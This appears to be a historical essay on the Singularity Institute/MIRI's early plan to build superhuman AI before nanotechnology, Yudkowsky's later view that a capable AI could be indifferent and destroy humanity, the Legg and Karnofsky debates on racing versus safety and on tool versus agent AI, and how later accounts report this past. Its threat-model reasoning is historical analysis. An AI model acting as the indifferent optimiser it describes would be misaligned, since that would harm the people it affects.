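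The race against nanotechnology came later. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky described growing up with the belief that scientists and engineers had given people nearly everything good, while fearful people tried to hold them back. He still thought the belief had some basis, citing an estimate that slow approval of medicines in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. But in 1997 or 1998, he heard fellow enthusiasts argue that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb, and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had noticed that humanity could go extinct.

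He decided to develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, rather than become more cautious about powerful technology in general. This was the plan he already had, "with a different reason".

Documents from the time support this part of the story. In November 1996 Yudkowsky expected the singularity to come before advanced nanotechnology, and by January 1999 he feared the opposite. He wanted to build the AI in both cases, which suggests that nanotechnology was not why he first wanted to build one. This doesn't refute the Plan's argument for haste, which could be good even if he found it after he had decided.

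### Friendly AI as a backup

The first doubt came in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled wondering whether people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. The old argument had counted that case as zero. If people would lose something they valued, L, then from their point of view

value of building = pG − (1 − p)L

and they had a motive to support a rival project that promised to spare them. This bothered Yudkowsky because he believed he had proved that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over the singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer to stay alive whether or not life had a meaning. He did not want Atkins to fund something without knowing what it might do.

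He therefore began to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality, in case it did not find one by pure logic. He later thought his reason for starting had hardly mattered. The work mattered because it made him describe a morality precisely enough to program, so he could no longer treat it as a mystery for the superintelligence to solve.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky called the Friendly AI of 2001 a contingency plan. Having one let him give up his old view gradually, admitting a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without facing one big mistake that would have made him reconsider everything. He dropped the plan for a huge open-source project but kept the rest, and still expected the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. Its April 2001 announcement, which promised to build the singularity directly,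 supports his account of this.

The documents support Yudkowsky less well on two other points, where he was harder on his younger self than they justify. He wrote that he had formed his strategy between 1996 and 2000 without considering Friendly AI at all, and had seen no hint of danger in any progress towards superintelligence. But the Plan had already called for some precautions in later versions of the AI. The abstract of *Creating Friendly AI* then treated it as an open question whether an AI would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", which sounds more serious than insurance against something unlikely.

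### A capable AI that doesn't care

In 2001, Yudkowsky still believed that a superintelligence might turn out well by itself. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he gave up this belief when he found a more general way to think about intelligence.

Yudkowsky had recently put a draft of his chapter "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" online. A reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that its AI looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably couldn't build a "Completely Alien Mind Design" because they wouldn't understand it while building it. In 2008 he considered this a poor excuse. People may think a flying machine needs feathers if they don't understand flight, but understanding it lets them build one in many shapes.

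Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen. If the effect forced C to happen, it also forced B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. Yudkowsky had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this effect, which had no thoughts or desires, gave him a third example. All three pushed events towards a small set of outcomes that would otherwise have been very unlikely. He called anything that did this an optimisation process.

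The new description removed a source of confusion. If you picture a superintelligence as a very wise person, you may expect it to notice that a goal is foolish and choose a better one, but you wouldn't expect this of a physical effect. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that predicts the results of possible actions and a function that scores them. The programmers could put in any scoring function, and the AI would be just as good at getting high scores. It could therefore be extremely capable and have no interest in people. In the terms of the old argument, G could be negative even if life did have a meaning.

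He later concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run" and stored energy that nobody would use. Presumably the AI would have gathered the means to achieve whatever goal turned out to be right, but never found that goal.

This establishes that a mind can have great ability without good goals, but not that the AI people actually build will turn out that way. Roko, a commenter on the essay, made a related objection, arguing that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind and that nobody had shown that self-modifying minds tend to become one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't fit the description, but held that the insight was still valid. The objection has become more important since, because AI companies now train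 their systems on human writing and don't choose a scoring function for the finished mind to pursue.

People disagree about when this happened. Yudkowsky dated it to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, dates the final realisation to 2003. One commenter remembered most of it happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did, but also remembered *Creating Friendly AI* coming out some months too early, in late 2000 or early 2001. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky announced the draft of his chapter on 7 April 2002. Gilliam's question came after the announcement, so the realisation probably did too, and either late 2002 or 2003 is plausible.

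### What the essays admit

Yudkowsky's main confession was that he had ignored the danger of the AI he wanted to build. He never had any code, but he did not use that as an excuse. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compared himself to someone who had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and fire it at his own head.

He also admitted technical mistakes. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he wrote that he had refused to define intelligence and had not believed there could be a mathematics of it. He had dismissed academic AI as "a sick, dead field" after reading too few books about it, and the wrong ones. By 2008 he thought an AI should look nothing like a human brain, which meant giving up the starting point of his 2002 design. He did not regret all of this, because his belief that intelligence had to be complicated had led him to study psychology, neuroscience and evolution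 instead of rushing to try out his first idea.

In the essays, he admitted that his early designs were bad, but mostly in the sense that they were dangerous. The comparison to a gun is generous, because it suggests that he could have built something that worked. He acknowledged that the 1997 proposals might be too incoherent for anyone to say what they would have done, but he did not discuss whether a small team could have built a working AI of any kind, safe or unsafe, from his 2001 designs.

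He said even less about dates. None of these seven essays mentions that he had expected the singularity between 2005 and 2020, or that the institute had hoped to finish its AI in about 2008. In September 2008 the forecast still had twelve years to run, so he had no failed forecast to admit. But the institute's target year was nearly over, and it had not started building the AI.

Only one remark in them resembles a date. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he imagined himself in 2000 thinking about lie detectors that someone might invent before the singularity, "sometime over the next thirty years". Yet his target date at the time was 2010. He may have meant only that lie detectors could take thirty years. If he meant the singularity, he described his earlier timetable as more cautious than it was, the kind of mistake hindsight bias produces.

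Later edits made the essays less faithful to the period they describe. In the book versions, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* replaces "the Singularity" with "the intelligence explosion", and *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* calls the institute MIRI when describing its preparations to write code in 2001, though it did not adopt that name until 2013.

### The argument with Shane Legg

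Yudkowsky had stopped trying to build an AI, but he had not given up on the goal. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he challenged readers to name anyone else who said that they intended to build an AGI, that they couldn't do it yet because they didn't know something, and that they were trying to find it out. He complained that AI researchers had no respect for this position and instead respected people who had code, or at least said they would write some once they had the money.

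Several readers were unimpressed. One compared him to someone who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it for a lifetime and then writing it down. Nick Tarleton, another reader, replied that a novelist would be wise to work this way if a bad book could end the world.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, had a more serious objection. He took Yudkowsky to want a very robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who waited for the solution would probably not be first, and their work would be unlikely to affect what happened.

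Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added to an AGI as a separate part. Making an AI do the right thing was the same problem as making an AI, but with most of the possible designs ruled out. He had already found some basic problems that looked fatal to him, and other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He compared the task to a blank wall that you either get over or don't. Nature isn't "grading on a curve", he said, so being slightly better than your rivals doesn't help.

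Legg answered that most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts. If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, Legg would prefer one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. Because the first powerful AGI was likely to be the one that mattered, he wanted to make it as safe as possible.

Some arithmetic shows where they disagreed. Let f be a careful team's chance of finishing first and s the chance that its AI is safe, and suppose that a careless rival's AI would kill everyone. Then

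chance of survival = f × s

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team that hurries has a 50 per cent chance of being first and its AI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, which gives a 5 per cent chance of survival. If the team waits for a full theory, it might have only a 5 per cent chance of being first but a 90 per cent chance of its AI being safe, which gives 4.5 per cent. The two plans are about equally bad, and a small change in the figures could favour either one. But if an AI built without the theory has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being safe, hurrying gives a 0.05 per cent chance of survival, and waiting is ninety times better.

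Legg thought partial knowledge would provide a worthwhile amount of safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would provide almost none. Another commenter, Yvain, suggested a compromise: keep studying safety until the last moment you could still beat your competitors. This is sensible if safety improves steadily with research, but it requires you to know how close your competitors are. Vladimir Nesov, who sided with Yudkowsky, accepted that a plan with a 1 per cent chance of success would be worth using if doom was otherwise 99.9 per cent certain, but he doubted that people who wanted to hurry had grounds for claiming even that.

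Legg was right about the order of events. Companies built powerful general AI systems before anyone completed a theory of Friendly AI, and the institute built none of them. Nobody knows yet whether partial precautions will be enough when AI becomes more capable than the people who control it, so the disagreement about s remains open.

### The same argument in the AI companies

Legg's reasoning survived in companies that set out to build AI themselves. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control the first AGI. In 2021 several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic, whose leaders have argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. This is the build-first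 aim again, with another AI developer as the rival instead of nanotechnology. The change makes the argument harder to use well, because each new AI company gives the others another competitor to worry about, whereas an AI project does not speed up nanotechnology just by existing. Each company can also believe that it is the careful one. In the 2008 discussion, Carl Shulman, who later worked at the institute, accepted that it can make sense to cut back on precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but he warned that the argument goes wrong when people use it "in a biased fashion".

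### What the institute said it was for

The institute changed more slowly than Yudkowsky did. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the main purpose given in the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute kept this wording for about four years after the date Yudkowsky gave for his decision to stop. The filings alone are weak evidence that it still meant to build an AI, because an organisation can easily copy an old description from one form to the next.

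Yudkowsky's own messages are better evidence. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and would gladly share his ideas if somebody provided at least $100 million a year. But he said people weren't paying enough attention to support that, which was why the institute was "for Artificial Intelligence". So he still saw AI as the practical route around the time of his realisation. In an update to the SL4 list on 30 April 2003, he asked for an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality to attract talented people. The institute cancelled its programming language, Flare, the same year. Although it was no longer preparing to write the AI, it was still looking for the people who would eventually do so.

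The institute then spent several years becoming a more normal organisation. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 the institute moved to California, close to the technology investors Yudkowsky had hoped to attract since 2000. One of them, Peter Thiel, matched donations of up to $100,000 in a campaign starting that December. The institute gave talks on the risks of AI at Stanford and elsewhere in 2005, and in 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit, which became an annual conference. Yudkowsky spent much of the next few years writing about rationality. In 2007 the institute replaced the purpose it had given in its tax filings.

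By 2011 the Singularity Institute's plans no longer included building AI. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the mission as "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but does not say who would create it. The institute wanted to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, attract people and money, and run itself better. It planned to look for researchers at universities and mathematics competitions. With another $500,000 a year, it would hire two more full-time researchers, among other things. In 2000 Yudkowsky had thought $100 million or more should be enough to reach the singularity.

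The plan also includes a short history of the institute. It names the three founders and lists achievements going back to *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but doesn't mention Flare. In the opening letter, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, wrote that it had been a leader "in studying the impact" of advanced AI since 2000, which was true of some of its work. Nothing in the plan mentions that the institute had originally intended to build an AI itself.

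### Karnofsky's critique

An outsider's description from 2012 suggests that the institute had kept open the option of building AI itself. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to the institute. As he understood the institute's case, someone might create an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years, it would be powerful enough to reshape the world, and it would wipe out humanity unless its goals were Friendly. In his summary, the institute therefore needed to develop a theory of how to make an AGI's goals Friendly, which it could then use "to build an FAI directly" or share with others working on AGI.

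The dates in this summary are Karnofsky's impression, and he wrote only that there was "some chance" of an AGI between 2032 and 2112. Still, that period is later than the one Yudkowsky gave ten years earlier, when he put 90% of the probability between 2005 and 2020.

Karnofsky's first objection was to building the AI directly. He thought that switching the AI on would carry a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster, even if the institute had a formal safety argument that it considered airtight and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He quoted a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong. Cryptography researchers have had decades to improve their methods, but they still sometimes prove that a system is secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that the AI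 might have safe goals but a false picture of the world. He thought that complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them and learn from the results, and this plan allowed only one attempt.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure of 90 per cent. But his objection was awkward for the institute because it relied on the institute's own claim that a small error would be fatal. Yudkowsky had decided in 2002 not to proceed until he knew that doing so was safe. If Karnofsky was right, no amount of theory could give Yudkowsky that knowledge, so he would have to wait forever.

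Karnofsky saw a different problem with sharing the theory. Some of the institute's supporters had told him that people would rush to build an AI that acts on its own, because it would give them power over their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do that would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures to stop such people would be more useful.

Karnofsky proposed a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both start by working out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user and leaves the decision to them. Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought most software already worked this way and that AGI probably would too. He could find nothing published by the institute that explained why it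 wouldn't.

This was a reasonable guess in 2012, and for a while it seemed right, since language models mostly answered questions. But companies soon let them browse the web, run programs and send messages, because an assistant that does the work is more useful than one that only describes it. Developers can still leave out the last step, as Karnofsky said, but he underestimated how often they would choose to include it.

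The institute took the criticism well. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the institute had not yet clearly explained in writing why the others were wrong. He put the point about tools in the second group and said he was working on both groups. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour, and by September both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had posted longer responses. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020.

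### From building to mathematics, and then to a halt

The institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It cut back its public events and turned to mathematics. One topic was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Another, which it called Vingean reflection after Vernor Vinge, was how an agent can have good reason to trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict. A seed AI would face this problem every time it rewrote itself. So the mathematicians were still working on the machine Yudkowsky had described in 1998, although none of them was programming it.

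Yudkowsky had postponed building AI until he had the theory, and the institute gradually dropped building from its plans without announcing that it had given up the idea. Its later work is harder to trace because in 2018 it began keeping most of its research private by default, but it never considered the theory complete.

The institute then changed its priorities because of language models. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it has focused more on governments and policy since 2023, and in 2024 it set up a team to study the technical side of governing AI. Its January 2024 update on mission and strategy linked to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the essay in which Yudkowsky explained why he had stopped trying to build AI. By then he was asking everyone else to stop too. The title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies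 the same warning to the institute as to everyone else.

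## 2012 to 2026: what histories of the field keep and leave out

MIRI sums up its history on its website in eleven dated entries. According to the first, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the organisation in 2000 "with the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI therefore openly admits that it began by trying to speed up what it now wants to stop.

The early plans had several parts, though, and an account can include one and omit the rest. It helps to check each account for four of them: an early date for superhuman AI; the institute's intention to build this AI itself; the race against nanotechnology, which was Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying; and the institute's expectation that programmers would write the AI by hand.

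MIRI's page describes only part of the institute's aim. It does not suggest that a small private team planned to run the first superhuman AI, so readers could assume that the institute meant to accelerate progress by giving grants or publishing papers. The page also gives no early date, reason for the hurry or technical plan.

One later entry may mislead readers about when MIRI expected AI smarter than humans. It reports that in 2017 the institute's leaders grew more worried that such AI might come "in the relatively near future". No earlier entry mentions when anyone expected it, so a reader would naturally assume that MIRI had always thought it was far away. But in 2002 Yudkowsky thought it would most likely come between 2008 and 2015. The entry may still be accurate, because the leaders could have come to expect it later and then sooner again, but a reader learns only about the second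 change.

### Muehlhauser's history of 2012

An earlier history from inside the institute is less frank. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote an account of how people came to see AI as a danger, as part of his series of posts *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The account starts with the writer Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that people were creating their own successors, and continues through Turing, Good and Vinge to the institute. Muehlhauser apologised for giving Yudkowsky more space than Hanson or Bostrom, explaining that he and Yudkowsky worked together.

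According to Muehlhauser, Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Yudkowsky discussed in May 2000 whether to launch "an organization specializing in AI safety". But "The Plan to Singularity", which Yudkowsky had published that January, treated safety as one feature among many. Muehlhauser mentioned the Plan only by name, along with other things Yudkowsky wrote around that time, so readers who didn't already know the Plan would learn nothing about its aim of building AI first.

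The history does include some forecasts, such as the 1997 prediction by Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, that machines would become more intelligent than humans within a couple of decades. Muehlhauser also discussed early AI scientists who had expected to succeed between the 1950s and 1970s and shown little interest in safety. He wrote, "We are lucky they were wrong about the difficulty of AI," because humanity would probably not have been prepared.

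The same remark applies to the institute, which had hoped to finish its AI in about 2008 and four years later still had no complete theory of how to make an AI Friendly. But Muehlhauser mentioned neither the institute's target date nor Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020. The history names Vinge as the person who did most to start the discussion but omits his dates, 2005 and 2030.

Loyalty doesn't fully explain the gap in Muehlhauser's history, because he was willing to criticise Yudkowsky's scholarship in public, and the plan to build an AI would have given him more to criticise. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "disorganized and opaque" as well as brilliant, and listed more than thirty works that Yudkowsky could have cited in it. He also wrote that for many years the institute was "little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's research". One reader commented that the post had reduced their hero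 worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent. Muehlhauser admitted that he had skipped many important events, and he asked readers to suggest additions.

LessWrong's *History of AI Risk Thought* summarises Muehlhauser's series, so it relies on his selection and is not an independent history. Muehlhauser also compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, but it ends in 1993, three years before Yudkowsky announced his first essay on the singularity.

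### What Yudkowsky and MIRI write now

Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky was much more direct. In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares describe MIRI as the first organised group to argue that someone should start work on making superintelligence safe, but add, "We did not start out saying that." They write that Yudkowsky "began by trying to build machine superintelligence, in the year 2000". He realised in 2001 that it would not necessarily turn out friendly, and in 2003 that this problem would be hard.

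Yudkowsky has more reason than anyone to be embarrassed by this aim, yet he states it plainly near the front of a bestseller. He has also recalled the change elsewhere, writing that the institute's main donor at first supported it on the premise of "charging straight ahead on AI capabilities". These repeated mentions make it hard to accuse him of hiding the build-first aim.

But the passage in the book is only a few sentences long, and it doesn't mention nanotechnology or the year by which he had hoped to succeed. Elsewhere in the book, he and Soares explain that companies grow modern AI rather than craft it, but their account of MIRI's beginnings doesn't mention that he had intended to craft an AI.

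Shorter texts leave out the original aim. The publisher's page for the book introduces Yudkowsky as "the founder of the field of AI alignment research" and doesn't mention what he first set out to do. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI (2025) wrote that its "main focus from 2000 to ~2022" was technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. MIRI's own history page contradicts this for at least the first year. The mistake covers at most three of the twenty-two years, so it might be a reasonable simplification in a one-sentence summary of the whole period. But it leaves out that MIRI, which now wants to halt AI, wanted to speed it up in those years.

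MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 also attributes its original wish to accelerate to an assumption that "greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". This matches the argument Yudkowsky made in 1997, but it explains only why he thought a superhuman AI would be safe. The reason for the hurry was nanotechnology, which MIRI's explanation leaves out.

### How long the institute meant to build AI

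Accounts that mention the aim of building AI first tend to date its end too early. MIRI's page dates the organisation's "pivot" to alignment to between 2000 and 2003, and the book gives 2001 and 2003 for Yudkowsky's two realisations. These dates mark when he came to see the danger. He could see the danger and still want to build the AI, because the danger gives careful people a reason to build it before careless people do.

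Yudkowsky still wanted to build a Friendly AI. In a talk that was online by 2011, he said the institute existed because somebody had to build one, and "'Someone' is us." When he and Muehlhauser revised the bylaws in early 2013, they listed research, raising awareness and giving advice among the organisation's purposes. The last purpose on the list was to implement a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals", but only "as necessary". The wording was a compromise. Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, but thought he had to stay open to the possibility. The institute thus kept the aim, if only as a last resort, for about ten years after the change that its present history dates to 2000–2003.

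Even people in the field are unsure about this history. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant asked another whether they were now convinced that the plan to build a Friendly AI had been "real and serious", or wanted more evidence. The other already believed that there had originally been such a plan, but dated it to 2004, give or take three years, and didn't know when Yudkowsky and his colleagues had changed their minds.

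Burden and colleagues (2023), in the academic history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that the institute later turned from trying to create advanced AI to making it safe, and that "it is not clear exactly when this occurred". Given the bylaws, that is more accurate than the insiders' date of 2003.

### Wikipedia's changing text

Wikipedia's editors have kept some version of the aim for at least fifteen years, but have described it in very different ways. In April 2011, Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* gave the institute's purpose as "to develop safe artificial intelligence software" and to raise awareness of the dangers and benefits of AI. The article also covered the technical plan, describing Flare as a programming language designed for the challenges of seed AI and explaining that work on it had stopped because the institute was concentrating on Friendly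 AI.

By about 2018 the article had been renamed *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and its first sentence said the institute was founded "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence". Its editors now relied on magazine and newspaper articles from 2014 and 2015 for the founding, and they no longer mentioned Flare or seed AI. This version is more accurate than the earlier one about the institute's wish to speed up AI development, but less so about who was going to write the program. The earlier version also makes safety a founding purpose, although the institute didn't give it that much weight until 2001.

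The editors have since moved MIRI's original purpose from the opening paragraphs to the history section. Someone who reads only the introduction will learn that MIRI's early work was on "friendly AI" and on predicting how fast technology would develop, but not what its original purpose was.

The article's treatment of forecasts is more misleading. In the version from about 2018, MIRI's researchers doubt the claims of Kurzweil and others that superintelligence was "just around the corner". They did express such doubts in 2015. But Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 2029, and in 2002 MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, had thought 2008 to 2015 more likely. The article omits this earlier confidence, so a reader would think that MIRI had always been cautious about such predictions. The editors have now reworded the sentence to say that MIRI's researchers doubted the reliability of such forecasts,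 but it still doesn't mention Yudkowsky's.

Two other reference works show that the aim takes little space to mention. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* covers the documents of 1998 to 2002 in detail, including the Plan and Flare. The *Timeline of AI safety* covers a much larger subject, yet its summary of 2000 to 2012 describes in eleven words how the institute's mission changed "from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI".

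### Journalists and academics

Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, in the version that DT Next ran, describes his early ambition fairly openly. Roose wrote that the young Yudkowsky wanted to build an AGI. He also quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said Yudkowsky seemed to think that AGI was coming soon and that he was "the only person on the planet smart enough to create AGI".

The profile also mentions the forecasts, but without a year. Roose wrote that Yudkowsky had "once confidently predicted, with mathematical precision" how long it would take to develop superhuman AI. That description might fit the 1997 calculation, in which two lines met at 2007.5, but it doesn't fit the range of 2005 to 2020. Without any of these figures, a reader can't tell whether the prediction was right, wrong or still open. Yudkowsky now dislikes such forecasts, and told Roose that people used to trade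 timelines "the way that they traded astrological signs".

He also told Roose that events "over the last 25 years" had not invalidated the theories behind his warnings, one of which is that an AI does not automatically become friendlier as it gets smarter. Twenty-five years before the interview, in 2000, he was only beginning to doubt the opposite view. He may just have been using a round number, but readers of the profile can't notice the discrepancy, because Roose says he moved to California in 2005 to pursue Friendly AI and doesn't date the earlier period when he simply wanted to build an AGI.

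Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a page from the University of Texas, gets MIRI's founding wrong and so omits the years when the institute wanted to build the AI. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares founded MIRI in 2005 and began with research on alignment. Soares was not a founder, and the institute was five years old by then. The date may come from the institute's move to California, or from an account that dates its interest in risk to that year.

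Burden and colleagues, the academic historians, write that Yudkowsky founded the institute "with the mission of building safe advanced AI" because of the great good such a system could do. Their account makes the founding sound hopeful, but in the Plan it was closer to an emergency measure, because Yudkowsky believed that humanity might have only ten years left.

How they divide the history into periods also affects which dates they include. They present most thinking before 2000 as speculation, and the following decade as a turn towards "more rigorous reasoning". Vinge and Kurzweil are in the first period, with a remark by the astronomer Martin Rees that the two men were at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. They give Kurzweil's date of 2045 but mention Vinge's paper without its dates. They place Yudkowsky in the second period and leave out his forecasts, although he made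 them from 1996 to 2002 with methods no more rigorous than Kurzweil's. They mention that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, but not what he had predicted in it.

### Critics

Failed dates are useful to critics, and some quote them. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes a claim from the early 2000s that the institute would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". It is the only account considered here that gives a date for when the institute expected to have its AI.

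The quotation is fair but incomplete. The institute hoped to finish in about 2008 and the Plan's target was 2010, but Yudkowsky's forecasts in those years ran to 2020, and Truthdig's sentence gives only the middle of the range. The article then moves straight to his recent warnings, as if he had kept making the same kind of prophecy. Critics as well as supporters can leave out inconvenient parts of the record, and this article omits that Yudkowsky had in the meantime decided his plan was dangerous and given it up.

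*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, gives more dates than any of the other accounts. Becker includes Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 and quotes Vinge's belief that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He also found a 1962 forecast by I. J. Good, who thought that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978. Good put the cost at $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and called it "cheap at the price". Three years later he had changed his forecast, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century.

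Becker is hostile to Kurzweil's ideas but includes his successes. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he claimed that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which has not happened. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower.

Becker's chapter also quotes a sentence from Good's 1965 paper that other histories leave out: "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Most people who quote the paper, including Muehlhauser and Burden and colleagues, start after that sentence, with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Thirty-five years before the institute existed, Good was urging people to build the machine soon, though he wasn't proposing to build it himself. Muehlhauser also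 ended the quotation just before the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good's paragraph can read as a call to build the machine, a warning about it or a prediction, depending on where a historian starts and stops quoting.

Some critics do not bring up the past. The science writer John Horgan had described the singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he asked Yudkowsky why that description was wrong and how Yudkowsky's view differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could time AI with Moore's Law because "AI is a software problem". He cared only about the point at which AI could strongly improve itself, and he said nobody could know whether that point was near or far because nobody had a graph of progress towards it.

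This position is sensible and almost the reverse of his earlier one. In 1996 and 1997 he reached his own dates by extending trends. He didn't mention this when explaining how he differed from Kurzweil, and Horgan didn't raise it there either.

Some outsiders have gone back to the technical documents. In a post called *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, Jeff Kaufman quoted the goals of Flare and described writing to Yudkowsky about some of the early work. Kaufman asked whether Yudkowsky saw it the way a scientist sees an old paper that the field has moved beyond, or as something to retract. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper.

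### Twelve accounts compared

The table includes twelve of these accounts. The answers for the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and for Ethics Unwrapped cover only the passage about MIRI's beginnings, and those for MIRI's appeal cover only the opening summary. "Partly" means that an account mentions the point without explaining it.

| Account | Written by | Early dates | Build-first aim | Race with nanotechnology | Hand-coded AI |
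|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's history | Participant | Partly: Warwick's | No: only the Plan's title | No | No |
| MIRI's history page | Participant | No | Partly: "accelerating" | No | No |
| MIRI's 2025 appeal | Participant | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Participants | No | Yes | No | No |
| Burden and colleagues | Academics | Partly: Kurzweil's | Yes | No | No |
| DT Next | Journalist | Partly: no year | Yes | No | No |
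| Ethics Unwrapped | University website | No | No | No | No |
| Truthdig | Critic | Yes | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Critic | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Wikipedia, 2011 | Reference work | No | Yes | No | Partly: Flare |
| *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, about 2018 | Reference work | No | Partly: "accelerate" | No | No |
| *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | Reference work | Not checked | Yes | Not checked | Partly: Flare |

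People remember the build-first aim best. Eight of the eleven accounts with an answer include it, at least in part. So it is wrong to say that histories of AI safety leave it out, at least for those that discuss the institute.

The histories leave out the race with nanotechnology most often. None of the nine accounts with an answer on this point gives it as the reason for building an AI. Muehlhauser's history comes closest, since it covers Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, but it doesn't connect that fear with the institute's hurry. Yudkowsky was already frightened of nanotechnology in 2000. Readers who learn only that he wanted to accelerate AI may think he was simply an enthusiast who became frightened later.

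Sympathy for the field doesn't explain which accounts include the aim of building AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares state it as openly as Truthdig does, and one organisation includes it on one web page and omits it from another. The dates show more of a pattern, since the two accounts that answer the question fully are both by critics. But two is a very small sample, and Horgan, also a critic, passes over the dates in his interview.

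Length makes a difference when the same people write both a long and a short text. MIRI's history page and the book's introduction include the aim, while the shorter appeal and publisher's page leave it out. Length explains very little of the difference between authors. Muehlhauser wrote thousands of words without describing the aim, and the Wikipedia article from about 2018 states it in the opening sentence.

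An account's subject is probably a better guide to what it includes. Someone writing about the institute has to say why people founded it, so the aim usually appears. Someone writing about the singularity, as Becker does in this chapter, has a reason to include dates. An account of the danger from AI can leave out both, and Muehlhauser was writing about how people came to recognise that danger. Popular versions of the subject don't cover nanotechnology or hand-coding, and only the two reference works that mention Flare mention either. But Muehlhauser did cover the founding of the institute, so his subject can't fully explain what he left out.

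### What a hand-picked sample can show

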